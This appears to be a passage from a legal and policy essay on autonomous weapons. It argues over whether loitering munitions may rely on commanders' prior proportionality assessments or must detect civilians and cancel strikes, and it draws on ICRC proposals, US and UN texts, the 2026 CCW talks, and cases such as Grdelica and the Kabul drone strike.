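The official commentary on the Protocol concedes that this view is "not without grounds". But it reports that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers may have to make very serious decisions about the fate of civilians. High command therefore has a duty to train even the lowest ranks well enough to act correctly.

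The Swiss objection helps defenders of autonomous weapons less than it seems to. Most delegations did not want a cut-off by rank. The objection was also about fairness to people, because a lieutenant under fire should not have to answer for a judgement that belongs to a general. A munition cannot be punished, so fairness is no reason to hold it to a lower standard. Even on the Swiss reading, the high command would keep every duty in the article, including the duty to choose weapons carefully.

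The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives better support. It is a non-binding statement of the law on cyber operations, published in 2017 by a group of experts that included Jensen. The experts accept that someone carrying out a cyber attack may not know its character or even its target, and may simply have instructions to deliver a cyber weapon against a predetermined part of a network. That person's duty to verify the target is then limited to what is feasible.

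On this account, soldiers may rely on others' assessments because they cannot check for themselves, and only to the extent that they cannot. This applies regardless of rank, so a private who can see the target has to take into account what they see.

### When the attacker sees a crowd

The same experts added that, although the rule is about planners, anyone who receives information suggesting that the target is protected, or that the attack would be prohibited for another reason, must take appropriate steps. This duty covers both grounds for cancelling and fits the treaty, since Article 57(2)(b) is not limited to planners either.

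Jensen quotes an example from the manual in which attackers have prepared a cyber attack and are waiting for authorisation while an operator watches the target network. If anything material changes in that network, the commander has to hear of it as soon as possible. Soldiers thus receive assessments of the military advantage from headquarters but also send news about the target back up, which the prior-assessment argument leaves out.

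An attack is excessive if its expected harm to civilians exceeds the most harm that the military advantage could justify. Staff who approve an attack have judged that the expected harm is within this limit. A pilot can rely on their judgement while the expected harm is no higher than they estimated and there is no news that the limit has fallen. If a crowd gathers and the expected harm rises above the estimate, the pilot can no longer infer from the approval that the attack is lawful, because the approval does not show how far the limit is above the estimate.

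Suppose the staff expected one casualty and the pilot, seeing the crowd, now expects six. The attack is still lawful if the target would justify ten casualties but not if it would justify only four, and the pilot does not know how many it would justify.

This makes sense of Homayounnejad's exception for extreme harm. A pilot who knows nothing about *L* can be certain that the harm is excessive only if it exceeds what any plausible target could justify. Zając adds that some targets are so important that only an extremely large increase in expected harm could make an attack on them excessive. With an ordinary target, harm to a handful of people may be enough. Between those extremes, a pilot with a working radio can suspend the attack, as the treaty expressly provides, and ask.

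Homayounnejad has a serious reason for caution. If a pilot spares a radar because of a crowd, the radar may guide missiles at the aircraft in the raid, and the pilot cannot know how many of their crews depended on the strike. A coordinated attack could fail if everyone stopped whenever they had doubts. A commander can deal with this risk by giving the pilot a higher limit on civilian harm for a vital target, but the risk is a poor reason to set no limit.

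The staff's approval is even less useful in the column case. They expected no civilians near the radars, so *H*₀ was zero, and they never weighed civilian deaths against the value of a radar. The munition therefore has no prior assessment of that kind to rely on in determining whether fifteen deaths would be acceptable.

The F-16 pilot has more information, because the target package contains an estimate of the harm. A pilot who could see the compound would be able to compare that estimate with the scene below.

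### A target that nobody has chosen

The argument is weakest where it compares the weapon to the person who carries out the attack. In the mission Ekelhof describes, staff found the compound, established that it was military and estimated the harm around it, which left the pilot little to do. A loitering munition that searches for radars does the pilot's job and much of the staff's.

| Task | F-16 strike in bad weather | Loitering munition searching for radars |
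|---|---|---|
| Finding the particular target | Staff, before take-off | Munition, in flight |
| Establishing that it is military | Staff, for that compound | Staff, for a type of radar; munition, by matching the signal |
| Estimating harm around it | Staff, for that compound | Staff, for the area in general; munition, if it has suitable sensors |
| Judging the military advantage | Commander, for that compound | Commander, for a type of radar or for the raid |
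| Choosing the moment to strike | Pilot, with the aircraft's computer | Munition |

The munition therefore replaces some of the people whose work the pilot could rely on. The cyber operator in the *Tallinn Manual* is also a poor analogy for the munition, because that operator attacks a predetermined part of a network.

Zając makes the comparison with pilots for a narrower case, in which commanders have picked a specific target and set a harm limit for it. He argues that a pilot with such orders is already being used as a tool, and that replacing the pilot with a mechanical tool makes no moral difference. That seems right for this case, but a weapon resembles such a pilot most closely when it chooses least, and the ICRC would not call it autonomous if people had defined the target and the weapon merely navigated to it and locked on.

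For weapons that do search, Zając's price tags rest on a claim by the lawyer William Boothby that the generic military advantage of destroying a type of object may be known in advance. A commander can assess that advantage for radars as a class, at least roughly, but nobody can assess civilian harm the same way, because it depends on who is near a particular radar.

The argument would also undermine a requirement that Jensen and many others take for granted, that an autonomous weapon be able to recognise invalid targets. The F-16 pilot relies on the staff to determine that the compound is a military target as much as to determine that bombing it is proportionate. If this reliance excused a munition from detecting a crowd, it would also excuse it from detecting that a radar belongs to the weather service. The usual reason for requiring a munition to recognise invalid targets is that nobody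 checked the particular object before launch. The same reason applies to detecting a crowd, since nobody checked the object's surroundings either.

A defender who wants to keep the requirement for invalid targets must identify a part of the proportionality judgement that people can settle without seeing the target. The obvious candidate is the military advantage, rather than the number of people beside the radar.

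Comparing the weapon with a soldier is also a problem because a soldier who relies on superiors has duties and an excuse for not doing more, while a weapon has neither. Zając accepts that autonomous weapons do not make decisions, and says the proper question is whether people can make proportionality judgements for them ahead of time. If that is right, the pilot's excuse does not carry over to the munition. Replacing the pilot removes someone who might have had a duty to cancel the attack, and the officer who launches the munition has to plan for whatever a pilot might have noticed.

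### What is feasible and what becomes apparent

The ICRC rejects the argument's conclusion. It writes that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", and cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence. If orders given at launch could satisfy every obligation, the drafters would have had little reason to add a duty that applies once an attack is under way.

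A defender can reply that this continuing duty extends only to what is feasible under customary law, and that under the treaty it arises only when the illegality becomes apparent. If the enemy is jamming the radio and the munition detects only radar signals, nobody learns of the column and nobody could stop the strike, so the officer has not breached the duty to cancel. Zając similarly argues that a weapon acting on outdated instructions because nobody can reach it is no different from a pilot or submariner who does the same, and that the strike is no more criminal.

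Submarines are the better comparison because navies send them out expecting to lose contact. A captain who sinks a supply ship on the previous day's orders relies on a prior assessment for longer than most loitering munitions could stay in the air. Without contact, the captain gets no updates on the military advantage of sinking the ship, but can still use the periscope to see whether it is in the middle of a fishing fleet. A munition that detects only radar signals gets no such updates either, and it cannot see the target's surroundings.

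The defender's reply may well clear the officer of failing to cancel the attack, but launching the munition could still have been unlawful. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a feasible precaution, including one that another weapon would have made feasible. One of its examples is a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for anyone to intervene. If the force could have attacked the same radar with a drone whose operator would have seen the column, the rules on precautions may have required it to use the drone.

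They will not always require it. Jamming could cut the drone's video link, and a piloted aircraft might not survive the air defences that the strike is meant to destroy, so a force may have no reasonable alternative to the munition. Even then, the ICRC's standard requires the officer to ensure that every strike the munition might make in those two hours would be lawful. To do that, the officer needs a forecast about civilians, which the commander's assessment of the radars' military value cannot provide.

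If the munition has a camera and software that can count people, detecting the column is feasible. The pilot above the clouds had no such count, but that does not justify ignoring one when the munition can produce it.

### The part of the judgement that can stay with the commander

Soldiers' reliance on their superiors supports a more modest conclusion than the original. An autonomous weapon does not have to reassess the military advantage in flight if a commander has assessed it recently enough for that target or type of target. The weapon still has to respond to a rise in expected harm, unless its user has good grounds to rule one out. In the notation above, the commander supplies *L* and the weapon keeps checking *H*, which is how a preset harm limit works.

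Even if software could judge the advantage, there are reasons to prefer this division. Zając quotes the lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard, who wants autonomous weapons prevented from making operational or strategic decisions without a commander's input, because strategic and political factors affect a target's value. Nobody expects a pilot to decide alone that destroying a radar now justifies twenty deaths, and a munition that did so would be taking on more than a pilot's role.

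It is less clear how recent the commander's assessment must be. Zając says that a pilot will usually carry out a strike of this sort within hours of receiving instructions, perhaps within a day, and that an autonomous weapon should keep to a similar period. But this comparison overlooks the pilot's radio. A pilot who hears nothing for two hours has some reason to think the raid is still on, because headquarters would probably have called to cancel it. When a munition has no radio or its channel is jammed, the lack of a call is not evidence that the attack should go ahead.

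The difference can be large. Suppose again that events change a radar's value once every six hours on average. After two hours, the chance that the original value still holds is 72%. If the pilot would hear of a change nine times in ten, then after two hours without news the chance is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.1), or about 96%. For the munition out of contact, it is still 72%. The munition would have to strike within about a quarter of an hour of launch for the chance to be as high as it is for the pilot.

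Sassòli's demand for constant updates is therefore stricter than any requirement armed forces place on a submarine captain, but close to what a pilot with a working radio receives routinely.

In the column case, a munition with a camera and a limit of two expected casualties would break off its attack. It would need no information about the raid, because fifteen expected deaths exceed the limit whether or not the aircraft are still coming. If the expected harm were below the limit, the munition would strike, relying on the officer's assessment of the radar's value much as a pilot would.

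A munition that detects only radar signals cannot make this check. The F-16 pilot could not see the compound either, but the staff had estimated the harm around that particular compound. The nearest equivalent for an unknown radar somewhere in the officer's area would be good evidence that no civilians will come near any radar there before the two hours end.

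## The case for a human who can cancel and for limits on use

An officer can easily be confident that no civilians will come near a target on the open sea, but nobody can be confident of that in a busy district. Many governments and the ICRC therefore want to confine autonomous weapons to places and times in which civilians are unlikely to appear. They also want a person in contact with the weapon who can cancel the attack if civilians do appear. Neither measure requires software that can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive.

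### The limits the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates. Nobody can do this for an unlimited range of strikes, so the ICRC proposes strict constraints that reduce the number of outcomes the user has to consider.

It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and it compares using them to firing blind. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would set limits on targets, duration, area, number of strikes and the presence of civilians.

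The limit on targets would confine the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. In one of the ICRC's examples, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. A weapon set to target utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Limits on duration and area reduce how much can change after activation. A limit on the number of strikes also contains the damage if the target profile is wrong. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for such a limit. It exempts some weapons from its ban if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

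The strictest limit would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would be a new and tighter rule, because the proportionality rule permits some civilian harm. If forces could follow it perfectly, a weapon would never have to cancel an attack because of excessive harm. Some forces already come close by using barriers to keep civilians out of the area where a weapon is active.

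The ICRC also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup. Horowitz and Scharre feared that a general duty to be able to abort would outlaw every weapon that nobody can recall, but this proposal would not.

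Although such features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, the ICRC thinks they matter when a force chooses between weapons. If a force has two autonomous weapons and only one is designed so that an operator can quickly deactivate it, the law may require the force to use that one.

A self-destruct timer is a poor substitute for an operator in the column case. It ensures that the munition endangers no one after two hours, but it doesn't protect people who reach the radar after forty minutes. When a munition is out of contact, civilian safety depends almost entirely on whether the area stays empty.

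### How long an area stays empty

If civilians arrive beside a radar at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance of at least one arrival within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 5% in half an hour, 18% in two hours and 55% in eight.

A larger area raises the risk in the same way as a longer flight. If there are four such radars and people arrive at each independently, the chance that civilians reach at least one of them within two hours is also 55%. If the radars are evenly spread, an officer who doubles the area and halves the time leaves that chance unchanged.

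The harm to civilians depends on whether they are there when the warhead explodes, and some who arrive during the flight will have left by then. The table compares the chance that a group arrives during the flight with the chance that anyone is still there at the end of it, assuming that the site was empty at launch and that each group stays for half an hour on average.

| Time since launch | At least one arrival | Civilians present at that moment |
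|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 5% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 5% |

If people only pass through the area, the risk soon levels off, and a time limit of two hours is hardly safer than one of eight. If they make camp, the risk keeps rising and a short limit is valuable. An officer therefore needs to know whether people tend to stay as well as how many there are.

It takes a long time to gather good evidence that civilians will stay away from a site. For the chance of one arriving within two hours to be 1% or less, civilians must come no more than about once every 200 hours on average. Staff could be 95% confident of that if they had watched the site for 600 hours, or 25 days, without seeing anyone. Few forces can watch a roadside for that long, and the result would hold only if conditions stayed the same. Conditions often change, because an air raid or an advance can drive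 people onto the roads. A fence, a minefield or open sea is a better reason to expect no civilians than a record of past traffic.

### What a supervisor sees

A person in contact with the munition can correct a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In supervised operation, the officer first enters the area, the time limit and the target profile. While the munition circles, it sends its position, fuel level and condition to a ground station, where an operator follows it on a map. When a signal matches the profile, the station shows an alert with the radar's type and location and perhaps a confidence score. The munition then attacks unless the operator orders it to hold or break off.

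A munition that had to wait for the operator's approval would no longer be autonomous. Requiring approval is slower, but it is the safer design as long as the link works and the operator is attentive.

The operator's ability to help depends on the information on the screen. If the munition detects only radio signals, the operator sees just a symbol on a map. That may be enough in the weather-radar case, since the operator can look up the location and find that the forecasting service has a station there. In the column case, the operator also needs a camera view of the road, from this munition or another aircraft.

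An operator has little time to cancel an attack. Suppose the munition dives from 2,000 metres away at 100 metres per second, so it hits after 20 seconds. It needs the last 3 seconds to pull out, the picture takes a second to arrive, and the command takes another second to get back, which leaves 15 seconds for the operator to respond. An operator who needs 10 seconds to understand a picture and decide can handle one alert, but if two munitions dive at the same moment, the second decision comes too late.

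Designers can give the operator more time by making the munition circle for a minute after the alert. The operator then has 75 seconds, enough for seven such decisions in a row, though the radar may switch off or drive away in the meantime. A ship's crew under missile attack doesn't have an extra minute, so its supervision consists mostly of deciding when to switch the automatic gun on and watching for a reason to switch it off.

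### When the link fails

Jamming, hills, distance or a broken antenna can cut the link. Designers must decide in advance what the munition will do when that happens. It could carry on and strike anything that matches its target profile, break off the attack, or climb to look for a signal and hold its fire until it finds one.

A hypothetical example shows what is at stake in the choice between striking and breaking off. A force launches 100 munitions, and each finds an enemy radar. Ten of the radars have so many civilians nearby that a strike would cause excessive harm. The link to the operator fails for 40 munitions, including four of the ten that found these radars. Where the link works, the operator cancels 90% of the strikes that should not happen and none of the others.

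| If the link fails, the munition | Lawful strikes | Excessive strikes |
|---|---|---|
| strikes | 90 | 4.6 |
| breaks off | 54 | 0.6 |

Breaking off by default prevents four excessive strikes but also 36 lawful ones. More jamming would increase both numbers, but the ratio would stay nine to one, because it depends only on how often civilians are beside a radar. If civilians were beside one radar in a hundred, the force would give up 99 lawful strikes for each excessive one it prevented.

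Striking by default is therefore easier to defend in the nearly empty areas to which the ICRC would confine these weapons than in populated ones. Even in a populated area, it isn't automatically unlawful. If a strike on one of the ten radars would kill 15 people, the expected harm of a strike without a link is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 deaths, which some preset harm limits would allow. But the force would be accepting that harm to destroy a radar whose current value it might also not know.

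The munition's default when it loses contact also affects what the enemy does. If it breaks off, a jammer is a cheap way to protect a radar, although the jammer's transmissions give away its position. If it strikes anyway, jamming removes a safeguard for the people living around the radar. The enemy might also try to send a false order to break off, so the munition has to check that its commands are genuine.

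A compromise is to let permission to strike expire. The ground station might send a coded message every minute, and the munition would stop attacking after ten minutes without one, so short interruptions would not end the mission. If civilians arrived at a rate of one arrival in ten hours, and staff watched the site until contact failed, the chance that civilians had since arrived unnoticed would stay below 2%. An enemy who jammed the link for more than ten minutes would still stop the attack.

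### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

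A munition that found no radar within its two hours would thus have to stop. The rule does not directly cover the column, because the column appears inside the area and within the time limit. It would do so only if the commander had made the absence of civilians one of the constraints and the munition could detect them. The directive also sets no maximum for the time or the area.

The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve each strike or always be able to intervene. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects.

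The 2012 version addressed lost communications for a different group of weapons, those on uncrewed craft that attack only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon lost communications, it was not to select new targets by itself. The rule kept jamming from turning a supervised weapon into an autonomous one, but it did not require the weapon to break off an attack on a target that a person had already chosen.

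### The draft of the UN expert group

Governments have discussed international limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

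The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft dated 18 December, contained weaker versions of many of the ICRC's limits.

| Subject | ICRC proposal | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military objectives by nature | Military objects, with limits on types of target |
| People as targets | Ban | No general ban, but no attacks on civilians |
| Duration, area and number of strikes | Binding limits | States should limit or otherwise restrict them |
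| Civilians in the area | None present | Measures to minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping the weapon | Human intervention as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |

The words "and/or" are important. Under the draft, a force could use a munition that no one can recall, as long as it destroys or disables itself at some point, even if a recallable version would have been feasible. (The general duty to take precautions might still require the recallable one.)

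Under another provision, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. This bears directly on the dispute over computed harm. Schmitt and Thurnher expect future weapons to raise their own limits on civilian casualties after detecting a concentration of tanks. Such a weapon would probably conflict with the provision, though a person could still send it a higher limit by radio.

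The draft also required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including a human assessment of the legal obligations. It did not specify how close to the strike the assessment had to be made, so an officer might have satisfied the wording by making it before launch.

The experts changed the text again before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting later that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the agreed elements still included a requirement for human judgement and control and measures for exercising it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with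 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, although it did not fully reflect the group's progress.

### States for and against binding rules

Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument and argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026). At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks.

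Austria told the meeting that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that a protocol should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft had been growing. Brazil expressed it on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70. Britain and China took positions in between. Both welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that all parties could accept, but neither called for treaty negotiations at that meeting.

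The ICRC's own analysis partly supports the argument that existing law suffices. The ICRC derives its proposals largely from existing rules, and writes that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the same limits. But states disagree about what those rules require. For example, national standards of certainty about a target differ, from "substantial" doubt to more likely than not. If each state decides alone how much control is enough, a munition that one army would have to recall could be lawful for another that reads the same treaty differently.

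The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open negotiations on a set of rules failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

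The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. States did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines because they found the convention's restrictions on mines too weak. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims, but adds that the reluctance of military powers has kept these mines from being completely eliminated. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would similarly leave out two of the states most likely to use such weapons.

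### What the limits cost an attacker

Critics of strict limits can point out that such limits remove much of what makes these weapons useful. Armies fight in cities, where civilians are nearly always present. They attack command posts in ordinary buildings and guns mounted on pickup trucks, though neither the buildings nor the trucks are military by nature. Loitering munitions are also useful partly because they can wait overhead. While one is there, a radar crew may not dare to transmit, which protects the attacker's aircraft even if the munition never strikes.

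If a crew switches its radar on once every four hours on average, a munition has a 12% chance of detecting it within half an hour, 39% within two hours and 86% within eight. Cutting the flight from eight hours to half an hour reduces the chance of a civilian arrival from 55% to 5%, but also removes most of the chance of finding the target.

The attacker could cover the same eight hours by launching sixteen munitions in turn, one every half hour. Civilians would be just as likely to arrive during that time, but the attack would be safer because the attacker could check the area again before each launch. No munition would rely on information more than half an hour old. A single munition whose operator renewed its permission every half hour would be just as safe and cost much less, as long as the operator could reach it.

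This objection is strongest against the ban on any civilian presence. Suppose one lorry driver is beside a radar on which an entire air campaign depends. A piloted aircraft could lawfully attack the radar, but an autonomous weapon under the ban could not. If the aircraft would use a larger bomb and do more damage, the ban might increase civilian harm in that case. The ICRC would have to answer that such cases are rarer than those in which the weapon misjudges its surroundings, and there is no public data to settle this.

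### Operators who do not intervene

Supervision protects people only if the supervisor pays attention and is willing to overrule the machine. An operator who has watched five hundred correct alerts has little reason to expect that the next one will be wrong. The tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. In their December draft, the experts asked states to mitigate it as far as possible.

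In the example of the 100 munitions, the operator caught nine in ten of the strikes that would have been excessive. If the operator caught only half, an average of three of the six such strikes with a working link would go ahead, instead of 0.6. Supervision would still be better than none, but a force that claimed to have a "human in control" would get only slightly more than half the protection it assumed.

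A nervous operator may make the opposite mistake and cancel many lawful attacks, and commanders may respond by discouraging interventions or by giving each operator more munitions to watch. Training, realistic tests and a screen that shows why the software chose a target can help with both kinds of mistake, but they can do little for an operator who has ten seconds to deal with four alerts.

### Jamming in Ukraine

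A rule that weapons must stay in contact with a person is hard to follow where the enemy jams communications. Critics argue that jamming will push armies toward weapons that need no link, whatever diplomats agree to. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this so far, because both sides use huge numbers of small drones and heavily jam each other's.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The rate depended on the part of the front and the operator's skill. Jamming was one of several causes. Many drones also lose their signal just before impact, when they drop behind trees or buildings.

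One response has been software that lets a drone fly the last few hundred metres alone, following a vehicle that the operator has marked in the video. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Gains that large give an army under fire a strong motive to stop depending on the link to the operator.

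Most of these drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a person has chosen the vehicle to attack. But the operator can't cancel in the final seconds. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, during which a civilian car might pull up beside the target. This loss of control is real, but far smaller than when a munition is sent to search for two hours.

Since 2024 both armies have also kept the link by flying large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The operator usually has a clear picture until impact and can steer away at the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break, so it would not suit a munition that circles for hours far behind enemy lines.

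So far, jamming has driven the armies toward both more autonomous guidance and a more reliable form of human control. They have been slower to adopt drones that find their own targets. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances in conflict zones, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that there had been no widespread rollout. An army would have the most reason to use such drones for deep strikes against air defences, where a cable cannot reach and jamming is heaviest.

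## How people cancel attacks and judge excessive harm

Much of the dispute over cancelling functions depends on assumptions about people. Sassòli wants a weapon to perceive changes as well as a person does, and supporters of human supervision expect an operator to notice civilians in time. Investigations of past strikes and a few experiments provide evidence on some of these assumptions.

### The railway bridge at Grdelica

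On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft hit a passenger train with two guided bombs on a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, killing at least ten people and injuring at least fifteen. The crew's target was the bridge, which NATO said was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The main public account is the 2000 report of the committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

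The next day, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the crew had released the first bomb from many miles away and steered it by watching a screen about five inches wide. He said the person steering saw a flash of movement less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed NATO's video in a technical report, disputed this timing. He argued that the real events were slower than the video suggested, so the crew had considerably longer to react. In January 2000 the *Frankfurter Rundschau* accused NATO of using falsified recordings, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2000). The committee did not settle the dispute, but it found that even on Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

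| Moment | What the crew could see | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the first bomb | The bridge, with no train in view | Hold the bomb, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to |
| Less than 7 or 8 seconds before impact (Wenz's timing) | A train moving towards the bridge | Steer the bomb away |
| Less than 1 second before impact (Clark's timing) | A flash of movement | Nothing |
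| Second approach | A bridge still standing and a train that the first bomb had hit | Hold the second bomb |
| Just before the second impact | Part of the train, through smoke and cloud | Nothing |

Whether anyone could have cancelled the attack depends on which of the two timings is right. Suppose a bomb can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. In *t* seconds it moves ½ × 10 × *t*² metres off course, which is 5 metres in one second and 80 metres in four. On Clark's timing, the crew could not have moved the bomb clear of a bridge about 50 metres long. If the crew had seven seconds and needed three to understand the picture and decide, the bomb could have landed 80 metres off course in the remaining four.

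Wenz also believed that the crew aimed at the train on purpose. The committee disagreed, because the crosshairs stay on the bridge throughout the video and the train comes into view only while the bomb is in flight. It concluded that the crew failed to recognise the train in the very short time available, and that the information on the first bomb was not a sufficient basis for an investigation.

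Dropping the second bomb is harder to defend, because the crew already knew that the first had hit a train. Clark said that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission", circled back and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. But the first impact had pushed the train forward, and the second bomb hit it too. The pilot may have aimed there to spare the passengers, although the bridge was too short for this to have protected them much.

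The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second bomb, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Amnesty International, however, concluded in *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia* that NATO should have stopped the attack once it was clear that the first bomb had hit civilians. Carla Del Ponte, the prosecutor at the time, told IWPR, an organisation that reported on the tribunal, that such differences arise partly because prosecutors, unlike Amnesty, need evidence that will prove a case in court beyond reasonable doubt.

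The decision not to investigate is weak evidence that the second release was lawful. The committee asked whether there was a crime to pursue, but when it discussed the incident, it did not weigh the value of destroying the bridge that morning against the lives of the people still on the train.

Both releases raise the question of excessive harm, because the committee accepted that the bridge was a military objective. The crew relied on an assessment made before anyone expected a train, much as Ekelhof's pilot relied on a target package. But this crew then learned something the planners had not known. There was time to suspend the attack and ask whether the bridge was still worth bombing that day, though nothing in Clark's account suggests that anyone asked.

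A munition with a low preset harm limit might have done better than the crew on the second approach, because holding fire required only a rough estimate of how many people a five-carriage train carries. But it would have needed a stored record of the train, because smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second bomb approached.

### Weapons steered away in flight

Crews sometimes divert a weapon after releasing it. A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light that the crew, or someone working with them, keeps on the target. If a civilian appears, the crew can move the spot to open ground and the missile will follow it, as long as enough flight time remains. Careful crews choose the open ground before they fire, so they don't have to look for it in the last few seconds.

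In January 2009, during its offensive in Gaza, the Israeli military released footage that it said showed crews diverting missiles in flight because civilians had come close to the target. By that account, the crews did not doubt that the targets were valid and cancelled the attacks because of the incidental harm they would cause. The footage is good evidence that people can cancel attacks for this reason, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the military chose which clips to release.

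Sometimes a civilian appears too late for anyone to cancel the attack. In March 2018, a British drone crew fired at three Islamic State fighters in Syria, and a motorcycle crossed into the strike area at the last moment. Britain's defence ministry acknowledged that the strike had killed one civilian. This case also concerned incidental harm, but it is not clear that one civilian death would have been excessive even if the crew had had time to weigh it.

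An attack is easier to cancel before the weapon is released. In March 2011, British Tornado jets flew from England to Libya and returned without launching their missiles because new information indicated that civilians were in the target area. Nobody had to judge how many deaths would be excessive, since the aircraft could come back another night. The choice is harder for a crew supporting an attack that others have already started.

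NATO pilots stopped bombing vehicles in Kosovo on 14 April 1999 because they doubted that the vehicles were military. Their cancellation is among the best documented, but it came late. The ICTY committee found that casualty figures for that day's attacks converged on 70 to 75 dead and about 100 injured. Some of the pilots had been looking at the vehicles with the naked eye from 15,000 feet (roughly five kilometres), where they flew to avoid Yugoslav air defences.

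### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American commanders believed the driver was about to attack the airport for the local branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid group.

This was an invalid target, although the attackers had followed Ahmadi for eight hours, starting from a short meeting at what they took to be a safe house. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the attackers saw Ahmadi load water containers into the car and mistook them for explosives. Watching more video seems to have increased their confidence without improving their information.

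The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that the strike team also missed a child who was visible at the site about two minutes before launch. Said blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The review found no violation of the law of war, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

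Lillis and colleagues write that just after the launch, and seconds before impact, the CIA warned that civilians were likely in the area and that children might be in the car. It is unclear whether the military had told the CIA it was about to fire. To act on the warning, the crew would have had to receive it from another organisation and understand it while the missile was in the air.

The late warning was about incidental harm, but the more basic mistake was the choice of target. If the crew had received the warning earlier and cancelled the attack to spare the children, Ahmadi would also have survived. Because civilians are often near other civilians, a function that cancels attacks for excessive harm can also prevent some attacks on invalid targets, so it is worth having even in a weapon that recognises its targets well.

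The Kabul strike is also a problem for the proposal that a human supervisor should be able to cancel an attack. The team was watching live video and had two minutes, far longer than an operator has while a munition dives, but still missed a child. More time helps only if the people watching accept that they could be wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. By most counts, they killed a little over 150 people, including at least 120 children. The school was an invalid target. Investigators from a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and had not hit it by accident with missiles meant for a neighbouring military site.

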